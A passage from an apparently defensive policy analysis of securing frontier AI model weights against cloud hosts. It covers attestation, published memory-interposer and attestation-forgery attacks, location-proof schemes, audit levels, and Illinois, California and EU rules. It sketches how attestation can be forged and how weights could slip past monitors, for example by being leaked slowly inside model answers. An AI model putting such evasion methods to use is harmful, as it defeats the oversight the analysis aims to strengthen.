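The security company Trail of Bits admired much of Apple's design but warned in *PCC* (2024) that the guarantees to users are limited because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys." A company that controls those keys could in principle sign a false report, and an iPhone could not detect it.

### Who controls the root of trust and the key service

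Amazon is in a similar position with Nitro because it both designs the hardware and runs the data centres. A report signed by a Nitro server is good evidence when the suspect is a single operator who can't reach the signing key, but little better than Amazon's word when the suspect is Amazon itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that a provider must guarantee that nobody has compromised its root of trust and that the hardware measures correctly. They also cite NCC's report as third-party verification of how Nitro restricts operators, which overstates the report because NCC reviewed only the design.

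Other clouds offer protected servers whose root of trust comes from a chip manufacturer. Intel certifies a key for each processor. A small program signed by Intel holds that key in its own protected area and certifies another key, which signs the customers' reports. To forge a report, a provider would have to break the hardware or get Intel's help. This separation helps a developer that distrusts its host, although the developer now has to trust Intel as well.

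The developer should check which report it is relying on, because many cloud servers also have a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs them. A TPM can be a physical chip, but a rented server often has a virtual one, which the provider's software emulates. Rezabek and colleagues warn that a compromised host can undermine a virtual TPM, so a developer that relies on the virtual TPM's signature may still be trusting the provider.

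The location of the key service matters just as much, because whoever controls the list of approved measurements can add c21e to it.

| Where the key service runs | Who could still get the key improperly |
|---|---|
| With the cloud provider | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account and edits the list |
| On the developer's own machine | A dishonest employee of the developer, or a hacker who exploits a mistake in how it checks reports |
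| Inside the protected area | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection or finds a flaw in the key service's code |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a provider's key service the most convenient option, but say it undermines the assurance that the provider can't read the weights. Holding the key outside the cloud, as with Google's External Key Manager, avoids this problem only if the outside system checks attestation reports rather than relying on Google's stated reasons. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the last arrangement in the table, because the key must be created in the protected area and stay there.

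### Three attacks on protected memory

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use a small device attached between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with DDR4 memory | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
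| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | The server's memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | The server's memory, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, and theft of secret keys from a protected AMD server |

Researchers at KU Leuven, in Belgium, built the Battering RAM device with colleagues in Birmingham. The university says that the attack can leave no trace, and names data-centre maintenance staff among the people who might have the necessary access. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team used parts that anyone can buy second-hand. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did the same for *TEE.fail*, and note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

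WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. If a program stores the same data in the same place twice, the encrypted result is identical, so someone watching the memory can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the method to protect up to a terabyte, roughly the scale a large model needs.

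The forged reports are the most serious result for model weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine with up-to-date security and could then sign any report they liked. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Chuang's team also used a report from an accelerator in another computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running a language-model application with no protection.

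In the login-tool example, an operator with such a key wouldn't need to open any server that runs the developer's model. They could attack one processor on a workbench, sign a report containing the approved value 7f3a, and have the weights' key sent to an unprotected machine. A key service that checked only the signature and the measurement would accept the report.

### When the suspect owns the building

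The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which criticizes all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent.

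The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can repair the flaw their attack exploits, and Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption through such updates. Intel offers an optional setting that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but it lists both families among those that TEE.fail affects.

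The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many customers. A bank may worry that a hacker will take over the hypervisor, and the data centre's guards keep that hacker away from the motherboard. But the developer of a leading AI model may worry about the host itself, which employs the guards. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these systems are supposed to address. He is right about the case Habryka imagined, in which an executive at the host orders the theft.

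The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, sets a more modest goal. It aims to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever runs the machine. The price of a €50 device would not deter an attacker from stealing a leading model. The attacker would still have to find skilled people who will take part and keep quiet, and would risk being noticed.

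For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND requires a protected area that includes defences against physical attack, which is more than current processors offer. Intel and AMD claim that their processors resist passive attacks, such as reading data from memory chips after removing them, but they exclude the active tampering used in 2025 from that claim.

So a developer that relies on attestation still needs evidence about doors, passes and cameras, which a SOC 2 examination supplies only in part.

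### Attacks from software in 2026

Two newer attacks on AMD's processors don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one of them, Fabricked, which researchers presented at USENIX Security 2026. It lets a malicious cloud host read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. The attack falls within AMD's threat model, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a malicious host.

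*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. The processor derives its report-signing keys from that secret. Anyone who has the secret could sign reports that appear to come from that processor, and the title suggests that these could include claims of fully updated firmware. Someone who had already stolen the secret would still have it after an update.

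Attestation is therefore only as reliable as the processor that produces it. Before relying on it, a developer should ask which processor generation its host uses, which published attacks affect that generation, and whether the manufacturer still treats the processor's keys as valid.

### Proving where a machine is

Rezabek and colleagues observe that an attestation report establishes which code is running but not where. They propose combining the processor's report with a second one from the machine's TPM, which the cloud provider vouches for. A thief running a tampered server at home couldn't produce the second report. They tested a version on Intel machines in Google's cloud.

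Sakurai suggests a simpler method that uses each processor's unique identifier, which the manufacturer ties to the processor's signing key. The organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the key service checks that the identifier in the report has a certificate. A forged report still carries the identifier of the processor whose key the attacker stole, so a report forged with a key from the attacker's own processor would fail. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with a key that ties the reports to the provider.

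These methods would block the cheapest use of TEE.fail, but they don't protect a developer from its host. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as trustworthy because the provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering. This reasoning has the same weakness as NCC's argument about the incentives of Amazon's employees.

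The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a developer needs, because outsiders take part. Several independent organisations keep a joint register that records where each processor is. Adding a machine requires majority approval and can involve a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag. This is costly, as Sakurai notes, but the weights of a leading model may justify the expense.

A developer could adapt the idea by having an independent inspector examine the servers, seal their cases and record the processors' identifiers. The developer's key service would release the key only to those processors, and a later inspector would check the seals. The provider could still tamper with a server between visits, but it would have to break the seal on an inspected server and could no longer use just any spare processor.

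### What developers have said about their own weights

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for protecting the company's weights with attestation, but Anthropic hasn't claimed, in the statements discussed here, that Claude runs on it. Most of the serving software would run outside the protected environment, where engineers can change it often. A small loader on a separate virtual server would decrypt the weights and pass them only to the accelerator. The loader would run only programs signed by an internal system that requires review by several engineers. A key server would check the loader's attestation before releasing the keys.

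This could greatly reduce what an intruder gains by breaking into Anthropic's serving software, but it offers less protection against the host. Anthropic said that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established, and that in the meantime it would "rely on our compute providers" for the security of the data centre and the hypervisor. The hypervisor separates the loader from everything else, so an operator who could alter it might reach the weights. Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by independent parties, and described all of this work as "still early".

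A year later, Jason Clinton, the Anthropic security officer who had replied to Habryka, gave a keynote at a confidential computing conference. In his abstract, Clinton (2026) argues that AI models will soon find software flaws before attackers can exploit them, and that this advantage would reverse overnight if the weights leaked. He calls confidential computing "the control that protects the control". The phrase shows how important he thinks it is, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic uses it for Claude.

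Developers have another reason to adopt hardware attestation. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the same protected area can hold both users' requests and the weights, so a thief would have to break the same protections to get either. AWS already says attestation backs the services that handle weights in Mantle, but that is the host's claim about its own system.

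A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a similar claim could name the company whose hardware signs the reports, state who runs the key service, and publish the loader's code and approved measurements. If the loader were general-purpose, none of this would reveal anything about the weights.

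## Proposals and laws for audits that rely less on the company's word

Attestation leaves some questions open, such as who opened a server's case. A SOC 2 auditor investigates these largely with records the company produced. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit for AI developers, each of which relies less on trust than the one below it. At the highest level, the auditors would allow for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive them. Illinois, California and the European Union have adopted rules on AI audits or weight security, but none of these rules gives an auditor the right to demand records from a cloud provider that hosts another company's model.

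### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover the theft of weights along with misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They call their levels AI Assurance Levels, and each level includes the access listed above it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
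| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; written statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
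| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; data centres and staff at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors are very uncertain about the costs, and for the last two dates they assume that large investments begin soon. When they wrote, they considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

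At level 1, the auditor tests the model for dangerous capabilities, reads the documents and interviews key staff. These checks can expose a glaring contradiction between a company's policy and its paperwork, but not a gap between the paperwork and what staff do, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's earlier reviews of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level.

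Level 2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat some of the company's own tests, read the records of its decisions, and ask people in different departments how those decisions were really made. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. This should reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and basic security failures. But the auditors assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss long-running concealment.

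At level 3, auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring alerts them to changes, and they can examine any company activity. Someone other than the audited company must pay them, which would remove the payment incentive that affects SOC 2 auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect most concealment if the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who had compromised the monitoring, or tampered with the hardware before delivery, might still go undetected.

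Level 4 auditors would test the monitoring too. Several independently chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, would try to defeat it, take sample hardware apart, and inspect buildings without warning. The paper borrows this standard from arms control and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Even at Level 4, a wholly new method of evasion could succeed.

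### One claim at each level

Brundage and colleagues wrote the scheme for developers and left out companies that only run or build on other companies' models. They do want auditors to examine the computing hardware a developer uses, and they warn that access to it could be a weak link. The table goes beyond their scheme by applying its levels to a cloud provider, specifically to the claim that no operator copied a particular set of weights last year.

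| Level | What the auditor needs from the developer | What the auditor needs from the cloud provider | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of the places where it put the weights, and a statement that it knows of no theft | Its SOC 2 report, and a statement that no operator copied the weights | Either statement |
| 2 | Logs from its key service, records of server starts, and incident reports | A sample of operator sessions with the matching tickets; the storage system's own record of reads on days the auditor picks; interviews with support engineers | An operator made a copy outside the sample, or someone falsified the records |
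| 3 | Continuous access to those records, and its contracts and messages with the provider | Continuous access to all logs, source code and software releases; authority to examine any tool or server room | Someone compromised the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4 | Attestation reports for every server that received the key | Logs that operators can't alter; unannounced entry; servers to take apart; permission for staff to speak to the auditors | An operator used a method that nobody had foreseen |

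An auditor who starts work today can't observe what happened last year, however large the budget. Levels 3 and 4 depend on such observation, so they could support the claim about "last year" only if monitoring had been running from the first day of that year. Otherwise, the auditor has to use whatever records the provider kept. If the provider deleted its storage logs after 90 days, for example, the auditor can't recover the other nine months. A developer that may want such an audit in 2028 would need to agree on the logs before the year begins.

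Level 2 is also weaker for this claim than for most of the claims Brundage and colleagues had in mind. A sample is likely to reveal habitual neglect but would probably miss a single copy of the weights, as in a SOC 2 examination. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They treat it as a problem of completeness, because one small fact missing from the evidence can reverse the conclusion.

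### Looking for an act that left no record

For high assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend methods that don't depend on the company's list of events. One is unannounced inspection, which is useful against devices attached to servers, such as those used in the 2025 attacks on protected memory.

Inspections are more likely to find the device the longer it stays in place. Suppose inspectors visit one data centre on 12 random days a year and always recognise the device if it is there. If an operator leaves it in place for 60 days, they have almost a 90% chance of finding it. If the operator removes it after a day, the chance is about 3%. If the developer's weights are in 20 data centres and the inspectors spread the same 12 visits among them at random, the chance of finding even the 60-day device is about 9%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that inspections would work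 much better if the developer kept its weights at fewer sites.

A quick theft may leave no device to find, but someone else may know about it. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers who report theft or undisclosed computing. For a claim about operators, the reward would have to be open to the cloud provider's staff and contractors, and the provider would have to release them from any confidentiality agreement that stops them from speaking to the auditor. Rewards should work best against the plot Habryka imagined, in which an executive needs help from several people, but they do little against an operator who acts alone and tells nobody. The auditor would also have to check each report, since a large reward might attract false ones.

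Independent monitoring can detect a copy of the weights as it is transferred out. The authors mention embedded auditors, who work inside the company with at least as much access as an ordinary employee. Regulators already embed staff at systemically important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants in the United States. The six METR employees whom Anthropic has agreed to admit have a similar role, but at the developer rather than at the cloud providers that host its models.

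The authors also suggest a data diode, a link that lets data travel in only one direction. It could send an auditor a small, agreed amount of information from a data centre, and nobody could use it to send commands back in. To help detect weight theft, it might report how much data left the machines that hold the model, which would make an unexplained terabyte easy to notice. However, it would miss a stolen drive, and an operator could avoid notice by sending the weights out slowly, hidden among the model's answers to customers.

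### Objections to deeper audits

An auditor who can examine everything is one more person who could leak the weights, and a hacker may find it easier to break into the auditor's laptop than into the data centre. RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights would leave little room for a team of auditors.

Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored devices, undergo background checks, and divide the sensitive material so that no one person sees all of it. Technical methods might eventually help too. For example, a *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but it still takes too much computation to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets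 an evaluator and a developer hide their material from each other inside protected hardware, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The objection is weaker for the copying claim than for many others, because the auditor needs to know who read the file but doesn't need to read it. But a list of the provider's emergency tools and software weaknesses would help an attacker, and the storage logs would contain other customers' activity. A cloud provider therefore has more reason than a developer to insist that auditors work on site and take nothing away.

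Cost is another objection. The paper proposes reserving the expensive levels for the most serious risks. It recommends level 1 for all developers of leading models and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. It also predicts that automation will lower some costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more thorough work. The estimate of several million dollars a year seems small beside the training costs that RAND reported, but it is for auditing a developer. An audit that also covered three cloud providers, each with many data centres, would presumably cost much more.

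Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many of the experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let people who had recently left an AI company do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. To find more auditors, they propose accreditation, extra training for academic researchers, and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists from several organisations.

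They point out that information security already has established assessment firms and penetration testers. This should help with checking the copying claim, which requires more expertise in cloud systems than in AI. But many of the best candidates may have worked for Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which would create the same conflict of interest with the hosts.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer

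Companies have little reason to buy an expensive audit that might embarrass them unless a customer, insurer or law requires it. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's new statute as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026).

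The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

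The audit covers weight security. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A cloud provider's operator who copied the weights would be either an internal or an external party, so whether the operator counts as an insider matters less here than under Anthropic's policy.

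The Illinois General Assembly hasn't defined "unreleased". The natural meaning is weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include those of a model it sells only through an online service. But a developer might argue that the word covers only models it hasn't yet launched, in which case the clause wouldn't apply to the weights of its commercial models. The developer also writes the framework, so if it promises only modest protection against its hosts, the auditor can still find that it kept this promise.

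The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which seems broad enough to include a host's access logs. But the Act imposes its duties on developers, and it doesn't mention cloud providers or give the auditor any power to demand documents from them. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for making its employees and contractors carry out the framework. If a host counts as a contractor, the auditor could ask how the developer supervises it, but the developer could answer with the host's SOC 2 report.

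A host that also develops its own models isn't much closer to this kind of audit. McDonald Hopkins expect the law to affect Google, for example, but Google's auditor would check how Google protects its own models, because the framework applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". The auditor might visit a data centre that also holds Claude's weights and have no duty to ask about them.

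The auditor's report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If nobody looked at the host's records, a careful reader might be able to tell from this description, unless the developer redacted that part for security reasons. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs about $1 million, so the penalty alone may not persuade a rich company to pay for a thorough audit.

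The Act is weaker still on reporting theft. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights or their removal qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered an operator had copied its model wouldn't have to tell the state on that ground unless someone was hurt or killed. The Act's whistleblower section offers no rewards and protects a developer's own risk staff, so an engineer at a company that only hosts models would have to rely on other laws.

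### California: rules for auditors

California has started with a law on auditors, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and may suspend them for lapses in their own cybersecurity.

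SB 813 explicitly doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The bill doesn't require model weights to be secured or grant any power to obtain evidence from a cloud provider.

The companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove offenders. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, which was closer to the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues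 recommend, but legislators dropped that provision.

These rules could make a future audit more trustworthy, but they would apply to a cloud provider's SOC 2 examination only if it counted as a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines that as an audit of AI system controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, which probably excludes an ordinary SOC 2 examination.

More duties may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements. DLA Piper report that two members of Congress have released a draft that would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Illinois's first compulsory audits, however, won't begin until 2028 under current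 law.

### The European code: security duties at the data centre

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but developers that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The same website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could begin to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

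The code is more specific about physical security than either American state's law. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must restrict entry to data centres to people who need it and have the sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices. They must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", access to unreleased model parameters (the weights). A host's technician who has no permission to see the weights but could reach the server seems to fit that description. Anthropic's 2025 policy left such a person's position unclear.

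The developer still partly defines this protection. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal", and ASIS International adds that the developer must name the attackers it intends to resist, including insiders. METR (2025) drew up an example framework based on the code, in which the developer encrypts unreleased weights and limits unmonitored access to them. The requirement doesn't apply to a model inferior to one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

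The code also calls for independent outsiders to evaluate models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator, or if their model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply. But an evaluator testing whether a model can help make a weapon needs access to the model, and has no reason to check who entered the server room.

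A voluntary code binds only those who sign it. A developer that rents its servers would therefore have to get the host to agree to the inspections and background checks, or rely on the host's word that it carries them out.

### Bringing the host in by contract

As of early October 2026, the rules compare as follows.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
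| Status | Signed; audits from 2028 | Signed; criteria for auditors due by 2028, register by 2029 | In use; Commission enforcement of the underlying Act since August 2026 |
| Who faces an audit | Large developers, every year | Nobody, unless another law or a contract requires it | Developers that sign, through outside evaluations of their models |
| Does it cover weight security? | Yes, for "unreleased" weights | No | Yes, including data centres and contractors |
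| May the auditor demand evidence from a cloud provider? | Not under the Act | No | Not from a provider that hasn't signed |

A developer can fill in the last row itself when it negotiates with a host. The contract could let the developer's auditor read the logs of access to its weights, interview the engineers who maintain the machines, and enter the server rooms without notice. It could also set how long the host must keep its logs. A small developer is unlikely to get these terms, but a host that earns a lot from selling a leading model might accept them.

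The contract should also specify what happens if the host refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. If the host withholds the logs, that inference would count against the developer, whose audit it is, unless the auditor states that the host refused.
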